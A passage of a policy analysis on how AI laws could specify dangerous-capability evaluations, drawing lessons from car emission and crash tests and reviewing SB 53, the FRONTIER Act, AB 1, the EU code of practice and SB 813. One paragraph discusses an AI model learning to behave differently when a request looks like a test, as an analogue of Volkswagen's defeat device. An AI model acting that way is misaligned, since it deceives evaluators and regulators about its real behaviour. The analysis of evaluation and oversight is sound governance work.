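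Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions outside the laboratory. In tests for the ICCT, a Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of NOx and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW averaged at or below the limit, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. A week after accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA announced that it would add checks for defeat devices to its inspections.

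IVL, a Swedish research institute, found that diesel NOx emissions on the road had barely changed across five generations of increasingly strict European limits. Another study, *Experimental Assessment of NOx Emissions from 73 Euro 6 Diesel Passenger Cars*, tested newer diesels on two laboratory cycles with different patterns of speeds. Most met the limit of 0.08 g/km on the old cycle. On the new one, the averages for the three types of pollution control ranged from 0.13 to 0.21 g/km, all above the limit.

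### A new cycle and a test on the road

The EU replaced the old test with a longer, higher-speed one, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicle Test Procedure, for new models from September 2017 and all new cars from September 2018. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff found in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (2026) that cars registered in 2018 emitted 30% more CO₂ on the road than the old test indicated, but only about 8% more than the new one did. For a car that emitted 130 g/km on the road, the new test would have raised the official figure from 100 to about 120, making it more accurate without reducing the car's emissions.

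The gap then started to grow again. By 2023 it was about 12% in drivers' own records and 19% in data from the fuel meters that new cars have had to carry since 2021. The records come mostly from private cars, while the meters also cover company cars, which tend to have larger gaps. Excluding zero-emission cars, average official emissions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by only 1%.

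The new test was least accurate for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or burn fuel. The formula for their official figure assumes that a certain share of their driving is electric. Suppose a car emits 180 g/km on fuel and nothing on its battery. If the formula assumes 85% electric driving, the official figure is 27 g/km. If the owner rarely charges the car and only 25% of its driving is electric, it emits 135 g/km, five times as much. That was about the average ratio for plug-in hybrids registered in 2023. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, gives an even higher ratio based on newer data.

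The EU scheduled corrections to the formula for 2025 and 2027. Díaz and colleagues recommend regular reviews as well, because the gap for plug-in hybrids grew by about half between 2021 and 2023.

A road test did much more to reduce NOx. New models have had to pass a test on public roads with portable equipment since September 2017, and all new cars since September 2019, according to *Real Driving Emissions* from AECC, an industry association. The first road limit was 168 mg/km, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 mg/km, according to EUbusiness. For new models approved from January 2020, the multiplier fell to 1.43 (AECC, 2019), or about 114 mg/km. Even the first limit was a big improvement, because IVL had found early diesels of the same generation emitting about 400 mg/km, roughly five times the laboratory limit.

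Researchers at TU Dresden (2025) used roadside sensors to measure emissions from passing cars across Europe between 2013 and 2023. They concluded that the road test had finally brought diesel NOx emissions into line with the requirements. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, also reports substantially lower emissions from cars approved under the new procedure.

The road test is less repeatable than the laboratory one because traffic, weather and the driver all vary. It would probably be hard to reconcile with the Sixth Circuit's definition of "objective", because nobody can duplicate a journey exactly. The EU therefore added an allowance for measurement error and reduced it as the equipment improved. A review of more than 550 tests supported cutting the allowance from 43% to 23%, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility*.

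Adjusting the limits also led to a court case. The EU's General Court annulled some of the road-test provisions in December 2018, as Wired-Gov reported, because the Commission had in effect relaxed a limit that only the legislature could change. A higher court reversed the ruling in 2022 because the cities that brought the case had no right to do so.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

Crash tests measured a stable hazard. A concrete barrier stops a car today much as it did in 1972, so NHTSA could improve the dummy without starting again. AI evaluations do not have this advantage. The gap between official and real-world CO₂ emissions from European cars took 16 years to grow from 8% to 39%, while OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after about 18 months.

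Crash tests also rest on well-understood physics, while AI evaluations have no comparable theory, as critics of benchmarks emphasise. But Europe's experience with CO₂ tests suggests that a good theory would not be enough to keep a test accurate. Engineers understood well how burning fuel produces CO₂, yet the test became misleading because manufacturers had strong reasons to adapt to it. AI developers would have similar reasons if a low score on a named test allowed them to release a model.

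Car regulators could check their tests against deaths in police records, fuel receipts and roadside measurements. Whether AI regulators can do the same depends on the harm. Cyberattacks leave victims and evidence, so a regulator could eventually compare models' test scores with the attacks people use them for, although it would often be difficult to identify the model. No such record exists for biological weapons made with AI, and a regulator could not responsibly wait for attacks to provide one.

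Legislators can meet the remaining condition by giving a regulator the power to revise the test. California instead left changes to SB 53's definitions to the legislature. The EU's requirement to use state-of-the-art protocols is easier to update. But a power to revise helps only if officials use it in time. The ICCT began reporting the CO₂ gap in 2012, and the old test cycle stayed in use for another five years.

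Evaluators can copy an AI model and its test software exactly, an advantage over the dummies of 1972. Two laboratories that use the same settings should get very similar scores on a question set. But if the law left elicitation open, developers would have as much room to choose a favourable result as manufacturers had under the loose dummy specification. If an AI law copied the words "objective terms", and courts read them as the Sixth Circuit did, the law would also favour question sets over expert attacks and studies with novices, which depend on the participants' skill. That could exclude the tests closest to the actual risk.

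A rule against defeat devices would be harder to enforce for AI. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, and investigators could look for it. An AI model might learn during training to behave differently when a request looks like a test, even if nobody at the company intended it. The nearest equivalent to a road test would be checking how the model responds to a sample of real requests after release. That could reveal a gap between test results and ordinary behaviour for common misuse, but it might come too late to stop someone using the model to help make a biological weapon.

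## Can the law give certainty without fixing a test in statute?

Several designs for AI law leave the test out of the statute and let the developer, a regulator, a licensed verifier or a technical standards committee supply the detail. Europe did something similar when officials added a road test for cars under emission limits that the legislature had already set. A test outside the statute is easier to replace, but companies may find it harder to predict.

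A hypothetical developer plans to release a model in March. The model answered 46 of 100 questions correctly on a biology test, and specialists have tried to break its safeguards. The company wants to know whether it must also run the $3 million study with human participants to comply with the law. The legal designs differ in how much of the answer the company could get before March, who would pay for it, and who would bear the loss if the tests missed a danger.

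### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that lawmakers should begin with broad duties, such as a duty to develop and release frontier models safely, and make them more specific as knowledge improves. It separates the question of how specific a requirement should be from the question of who should make it specific, although lawmakers often decide both together. The answers can differ between requirements and change over time.

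For evaluations, this approach favours an abstract duty at first, because nobody understands the risks well enough to choose a protocol that will last and many safety practices are still new. Developers would choose their own tests because they are best placed to invent better ones. Regulators and outside experts would watch developers closely and judge whether the tests were adequate. Meanwhile, the government would urgently hire people who could write more detailed rules later. Schuett and colleagues accept that lawmakers could write some requirements as rules straight away.

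The developer in the example would get little help from this in the first few years. It would pay for its own tests and could ask the regulator about the study, but it might not get a firm answer before March. If the question set later proved inadequate, the regulator could ask for a better one without a new statute. That would protect the public better than an outdated test named in law, but the developer might learn that its work fell short only after finishing it.

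The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues say that more rules might be preferable if people contest those assumptions. Most still look sound at the end of 2026. The risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face showed. Many safety practices are immature, as the short life of SWE-bench Verified shows. Developers' incentives differ from the public interest, because a low score on a dangerous-capability test lets them sell the model.

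It is now only partly true that developers are best placed to improve safety practices. They have the models and much of the expertise, but METR and Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) have also built important tests and testing software. A regulator could draw on that work without waiting for developers.

The other doubtful assumption is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, and an agency without biologists will struggle to judge a biology evaluation. New York's consumer protection department found only one problem among 32 companies even when it had a formula to check them against. It would probably have done worse if it had had to judge whether each company's own method was adequate. The best defence of the assumption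 is that misjudging one company does less damage than writing a bad rule, because the agency can correct itself with the next company, while the rule affects every developer until somebody changes it.

Schuett and colleagues' final assumption is that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. They can afford it, since the earlier estimate of $200,000 a year for legal advice is 0.04% of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold. But in the earlier spending model, a firm that had enough money to test did no testing when wide uncertainty was combined with a small penalty, because that was cheaper. Principles therefore need inspectors and meaningful penalties from the start, which is why Schuett and colleagues pair them with close oversight.

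Anthropic's position has moved in the direction they predicted. In 2024 it wrote that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today" and proposed trying out a testing system first, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). By June 2026 Amodei wanted binding tests and a power to block releases, modelled on aviation safety. But people who agree that it is time for rules may still disagree about who should write them. A legislature that starts with principles can also easily forget to revisit them, so a fixed date for reviewing each duty would help.

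### Frameworks that bind their authors

SB 53, which holds developers to their own published frameworks, is the closest American law to the principles-first approach. Anthropic endorsed it, praising it for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". Developers pay for their own tests, so the public spends little on choosing them, and developers can replace any that go out of date.

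A precise promise is legally riskier than a vague one, so lawyers have good reason to advise developers to be vague. Suppose company A promises to run a study with 200 novices in each group and to delay release if the model improves their success rate by more than 10 percentage points. Company B promises "appropriate evaluations". If neither runs a study, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from A but may be unable to show that B broke its promise.

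Developers had worded these promises loosely even before they became binding. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies and concluded that they worked better for improving a company's own practices than for holding it to account. Discretionary language limited what a regulator could verify, and companies had put off specifying some matters. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. The assessment appeared in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show whether legal force has made the frameworks clearer or vaguer.

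The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues calls California's approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. A company's commitments must be detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether it has broken them. For an evaluation, its framework would need to describe the kind of test, how hard the company will try to draw out the model's abilities, the threshold, and what the company will do if the model crosses it.

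A framework can also be too detailed. Publishing a test's questions would spoil it, and fixing the exact software version would force the company to publish a justification for every minor update. Under SB 53, a cautious company might then keep an old test to avoid the paperwork of changing it. A sensible framework could commit the company to a minimum number of attempts and let it use more.

Better frameworks would not help much if the threshold were too high. The developer in the example could promise to run the study only for models that score above 60, keep that promise and still release a dangerous model that scored 46. The developer would know its legal position, but the public's safety would depend on the threshold it chose.

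### Rules from a regulator, judgement from a verifier

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would take some of that choice away from developers. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, promised "clear rules of the road", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would require the Under Secretary to review them every year. Companies already large enough to need a framework would have a year from enactment to publish one. If the Under Secretary met the deadline, those companies would have about six months to adapt to the requirements.

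Meeting it could be difficult. New York's hiring law took 17 months to get final rules. At that pace, the requirements would arrive five months after the first frameworks were due. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) gives a worse example. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report.

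The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a federal licence. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, management and safeguards achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it is enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

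Applying the definition requires numbers that nobody has, so it is less exact than it looks. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion of benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model is acceptable if the chance of catastrophe is below 2%. A verifier that estimates the chance at 0.1% would calculate an expected loss of $1 billion and approve the model, while one that estimates it at 5% would calculate a loss of $50 billion and object. The evidence might not rule out either estimate, and the developer's score of 46 does little to narrow the range.

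Even if everyone agrees on the numbers, a developer could satisfy the bill's definition while leaving out a worthwhile precaution. Suppose the chance of harm is 1%, so the expected loss is $10 billion, and a $10 million filter would cut it to $1 billion. If the model's benefits outweigh its risk without the filter, it already meets the definition. A court applying ordinary negligence law would compare the filter's cost with the harm it prevents, and would probably find the developer careless for leaving it out. The bill would also tolerate more danger from a model with a larger market. The Under Secretary could address this through the minimum requirements, or Congress could require developers to take every precaution whose benefits exceed its cost.

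The bill mostly shifts the job of interpreting a vague standard from a judge after a disaster to a verifier before one. That still helps a company planning a release, because it could ask its verifier beforehand whether the study was necessary. The verifier would have to apply methods it had described in its licence application, but another verifier could give another company a different answer. A favourable assessment would not end the developer's legal risk either. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the bill preserves generally applicable state laws, which would include ordinary negligence law.

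Verifiers would have reasons to be both too strict and too lenient. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to reach acceptable levels, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. To protect its licence, a verifier could recommend the $3 million study and any others it could think of, whether or not they were useful. But the developer hires the verifier and could look for one that asks for less. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent.

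The bill deals more directly with obsolete tests than most laws do. An IVO would have to explain in its licence application how it would keep its methods up to date, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. A developer could then lose its verifier shortly before a release, through no fault of its own. Licensing several IVOs would reduce that problem, unless their methods all became obsolete at once.

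The Under Secretary could raise the bill's coverage limits but could not lower them. If better training methods produced dangerous models using less computing power, as Kaplan's account of recent Claude models suggests they could, Congress would have to change the law to lower the limits. Developers would get at least 180 days' notice of any increase, which would apply only to later obligations.

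LawAI's comments on California policy include advice that would suit laws of this kind. LawAI recognises that unpredictable changes are hard for companies to plan for, that legislators worry about agencies extending their powers, and that agencies may lack the knowledge to make good changes. Its suggested remedies include reviews on fixed dates, advance notice, and a purpose clause that limits what an updated rule may cover. For example, the law could let an agency cover additional models only if they are the most advanced in at least one field or substantially increase a specified risk. Developers would then know when the rule could change and how far, even though they would not know next year's rule in advance.

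The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on frontier developers. One national set of rules would give developers more certainty and be simpler to follow than four different ones. If the federal rules were weak, though, California could not require a better audit, so there would be no second chance to notice mistakes.

### Evaluators the state assigns

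California legislators are considering a different way to supply the judgement. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December 2026 to strengthen SB 53. According to her office's *ASSURE Act* (2026), the bill would require developers to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. The state would assign evaluators to work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

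This would make it harder to shop for a lenient evaluator, which matters more than who pays the evaluator's salary. An evaluator inside the company could also see how a test was run, including failed attempts and changes of method that never appear in a published report. The developer in our example could discuss the study with someone who already understood its model.

The evaluator's opinion would be useful guidance, but an evaluator at another company might disagree, and the two companies could then face different demands. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also become reluctant to criticise them. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at one power plant. California could set a similar limit for its evaluators and have them compare cases with one another.

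AB 1 would change, but not remove, the uncertainty over which companies the law covers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB*, a detailed reading of the bill, that it would lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations. Sacks attacked the same threshold in Anthropic's draft, but AB 1 would combine it with a spending threshold for the heaviest duties. The bill would also let California's emergency services office issue orders to contain a serious incident. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects its technical problems to need fixing.

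Massachusetts might act sooner. Its Senate has passed a version of an economic development bill that would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The House version has no such requirement, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree.

Putting public officials in charge works only if there are enough of them. Under OpenAI's federal proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, would evaluate each frontier model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the evaluation deadline.

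Suppose each evaluation needs 20 specialists for six weeks, or 120 staff-weeks, and developers release 20 models a year. CAISI would need 2,400 staff-weeks a year. Thirty specialists working 45 weeks a year could supply 1,350, enough for 11 models, and the other nine would reach the public without a finished evaluation. Developers would still know exactly when they could release a model, because the deadline would apply whether or not anyone had completed the test.

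### The EU's code of practice

The European Union has gone furthest in trying to give developers detailed but revisable guidance on an open-ended duty. On 10 July 2025 it published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts wrote after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. The code's chapter on safety and security explains how providers of the most capable models can meet the duties in Article 55.

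The chapter describes a process instead of naming a test. A signatory must examine four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must set measurable risk levels for its models, evaluate the models with methods that are at least state of the art, and send the EU's AI Office a report before release. The signatory pays for most of this process, which also requires independent outside evaluators except in limited circumstances.

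The code gives question sets, agent tasks, expert attacks and studies with human participants as examples of evaluation methods, but does not require all of them for every model. Our developer would learn that regulators recognise the human study as a method, and that it should be ready to explain why it did not run one. This is more helpful than the words "state of the art" alone, but the developer still has to decide whether to run the study.

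The Commission promised companies that sign the code less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways would get. It said it would focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that it could take their commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods satisfy the Act, and can expect more requests for information.

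The code of practice gives companies less protection than a recognised technical standard would. Under EU law, following such a standard gives a company a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities take it to comply unless someone shows otherwise. Following the code does not, although the AI Act lets providers rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a suitable standard exists. A signatory that followed the code in good faith would have a strong argument that it had complied, but no guarantee that authorities would agree.

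Most of the leading Western developers signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the Act. His complaint could make sense even though the code is a source of legal certainty. Signatories take on detailed commitments, many of which depend on words such as "appropriate", and a broken commitment could become evidence against them. The benefits of signing also depend partly on how the Commission later uses its discretion.

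Meta still had to comply with Article 55 after refusing to sign the code. It could choose its own methods but had to defend them. A company with a large legal department can do that more easily than a startup, which might sign because it cannot afford to develop and defend an alternative. Meta's refusal therefore shows that the code had drawbacks, but not that the statute alone was clearer.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and objected to other parts of the code, particularly on copyright. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on those subjects. For the argument over named tests, this is mildly encouraging. A company that has sued two American states over vague AI laws was willing to accept the chapter that deals with evaluations.

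Enforcement has hardly begun. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models started on 2 August 2026, a year after their duties took effect, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The unresolved question about OpenAI's RubyGems incident is an early sign that the code leaves some doubt about reporting. Only a disputed case will show whether following the code protects a company whose tests miss something important.

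If a method in the code goes out of date, a signatory cannot keep using it, because it has promised to use state-of-the-art evaluations. That protects accuracy but reduces certainty, since a company could comply in March and fall behind by September without changing anything.

### Technical standards that arrived late

A technical standard with a presumption of conformity would give companies more certainty. They could read the document, follow it and expect regulators to accept the result. If the document proved inadequate, the Commission could withdraw or restrict its recognition, and companies would lose the presumption from then on. The change would be public, and the legislature would not have to vote again.

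The EU planned to use technical standards to explain its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, partly because their committees had to agree on difficult subjects, such as risk management and accuracy, for many different products. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, so companies risked having to obey open-ended requirements without the standards meant to explain them.

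In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties until the standards and other guidance were ready, with final dates that would apply even if they were not. The legislature chose fixed dates instead, moving the duties for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline.

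Late standards were the main official reason for the delay, although industry had also lobbied for lighter rules. The delay spared companies from guessing how to comply, but in most cases it left people without the protection the duties were supposed to provide for another 16 months. It also created uncertainty about timing, because for most of the year before August 2026 nobody knew for certain whether the deadline would hold. A company that sold software to employers and had prepared for that date spent money that its competitors could put off spending.

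A law that depends on technical standards needs a fallback in case the standards are late. The EU could have let the duties begin on time while limiting fines for companies that made a documented effort to comply. Regulators would have collected evidence from real evaluations in the meantime, which could have helped the standards committees finish. But small companies would have paid for methods that the final standards might exclude.

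Standards committees would find it even harder to keep up with frontier models. If a committee took three years to agree on a biology test, a developer releasing four models a year would release twelve before the test was ready. Standards for parts of testing that change little, such as how to record an evaluation or report its uncertainty, would be more likely to stay useful.

### Colorado's unused defence

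A safe harbour leaves an open-ended duty in place but protects a company from some or all liability if it takes specified steps. Legislators can use one to reward good practice without making it compulsory. The certainty it provides depends on how clear the steps are and what the protection covers.

Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination relied on the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. A company sued by the state's attorney general could defend itself by showing that it had found and corrected the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and that it otherwise complied with the framework or a comparable one. The law referred to the latest version of the framework, so NIST could change what companies had to do without a vote in Colorado.

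The defence sensibly rewarded companies for finding their own mistakes and required them to fix the problem before claiming protection. But the NIST framework is voluntary guidance on how to organise risk management. It has no pass mark and does not specify which test to run, so a company's lawyer could still argue with the attorney general about whether the company had complied. The law also accepted ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard against which outside auditors can certify a company. Certification would have been easier to prove, but a certificate for good management is weak evidence that a particular model is safe.

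Colorado postponed the law and then repealed it in May 2026, before its main duties had taken effect, so nobody found out how well the defence worked.

Ohio has used a broader version in data security since 2018. A business that follows a recognised security framework can defend itself against claims that poor security caused a data breach. A safe harbour is easier to justify there because security specialists know that encryption and access controls reduce many common breaches, and insurers have records of what breaches cost. AI developers have no equivalent list of measures that reliably prevent a model from helping to cause a catastrophe.

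### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

California considered giving AI developers much stronger legal protection. The first version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private certifiers. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence unless the defendant had acted intentionally. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity".

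The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* defended limited liability protection as a way to create a "predictable framework" without heavy regulation. This was the strongest bargain available to a developer facing a vague duty of care. The developer could pay for a certificate and stop worrying about most lawsuits over injuries, and the public would gain an outside inspection that a company might otherwise refuse.

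To show what the public would lose, the Judiciary Committee described a company that buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer unless someone had acted intentionally. The committee also worried that companies would avoid looking for problems after certification and that certifiers would compete by lowering their requirements.

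Suppose a certified developer discovers a fault that has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of harm and would cost $1 million to repair. If the developer were liable for the harm, the repair would save it an expected $5 million in damages and be well worth making. Under the original shield, the repair would save it nothing in damages.

The safe harbour would not have been perfectly clear either. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill did not define phrases such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" and lacked objective criteria for approving certifiers. A safe harbour has to specify who qualifies, so legislators can end up arguing about certification instead of reasonable care.

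Legislators weakened the protection in stages. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the successive texts, ending with the law enacted in September 2026.

| Version | Effect in a lawsuit over harm | If the certifier missed the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Original bill, March 2025 | A certificate is a defence except against claims of intentional misconduct | The victim usually bears the loss |
| Amendment agreed in April 2025 | The court presumes due care unless contrary evidence overcomes the presumption | The victim has to produce that evidence |
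| Enacted law, September 2026 | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | The developer can still lose |

The final wording closely resembles the list of considerations in SB 1047. It adds little certainty, because courts could already consider whether a company had followed good industry practice. The Consumer Attorneys of California had made that point against the original shield. A favourable audit gives a developer better evidence, but a judge can still decide that the audit used the wrong test.

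Audits under the enacted law are voluntary. The state will designate expert auditors (IVOs), and each applicant will propose its own benchmarks and methods. A company may pay its auditor market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The state has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) gives a due date of 1 May 2027 and reports that Newsom ordered agencies in September to speed up their work on the audit laws.

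An intermediate draft would have given developers more guidance. According to the California Assembly committee's description in July, it would have created a commission to publish minimum and advanced criteria for assessing AI systems and review them every year. Legislators removed the commission before passing the bill. The trade association BSA still opposed a state verification system as premature, although it also wants "clear, workable obligations". Nobody can write such obligations until someone has done the preliminary work, and voluntary audits are a relatively cheap way to start.

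Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, warned California against relying on insurance without liability. A company that isn't liable for the harm it causes has little reason to buy insurance, and its insurer has little reason to demand better safety if it never has to pay. In a summary on LawAI's website, they call safe harbours that limit ordinary liability a "risky bet" while the size of AI risks is uncertain and nobody has identified robust protections.

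Their warning is strongest for the complete shield, because victims would bear the losses from a bad test instead of the developer. A supporter could answer that liability does little to prevent the largest catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Giving up some of that deterrent might be worthwhile in return for a serious inspection. But the original SB 813 would also have protected companies from smaller claims, including many they could easily have paid.

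A legislature could offer narrower protection, under which the state could not fine a developer for its choice of evaluation if it completed an approved one, disclosed the result and acted on it. Injured people would keep their right to compensation. The protection could expire after a year, or sooner if the developer learned of evidence that the evaluation had missed a danger. Our developer would then know by March whether it risked a fine for skipping the human study, but it would still have a reason to pay for the study if its own scientists doubted the score of 46.
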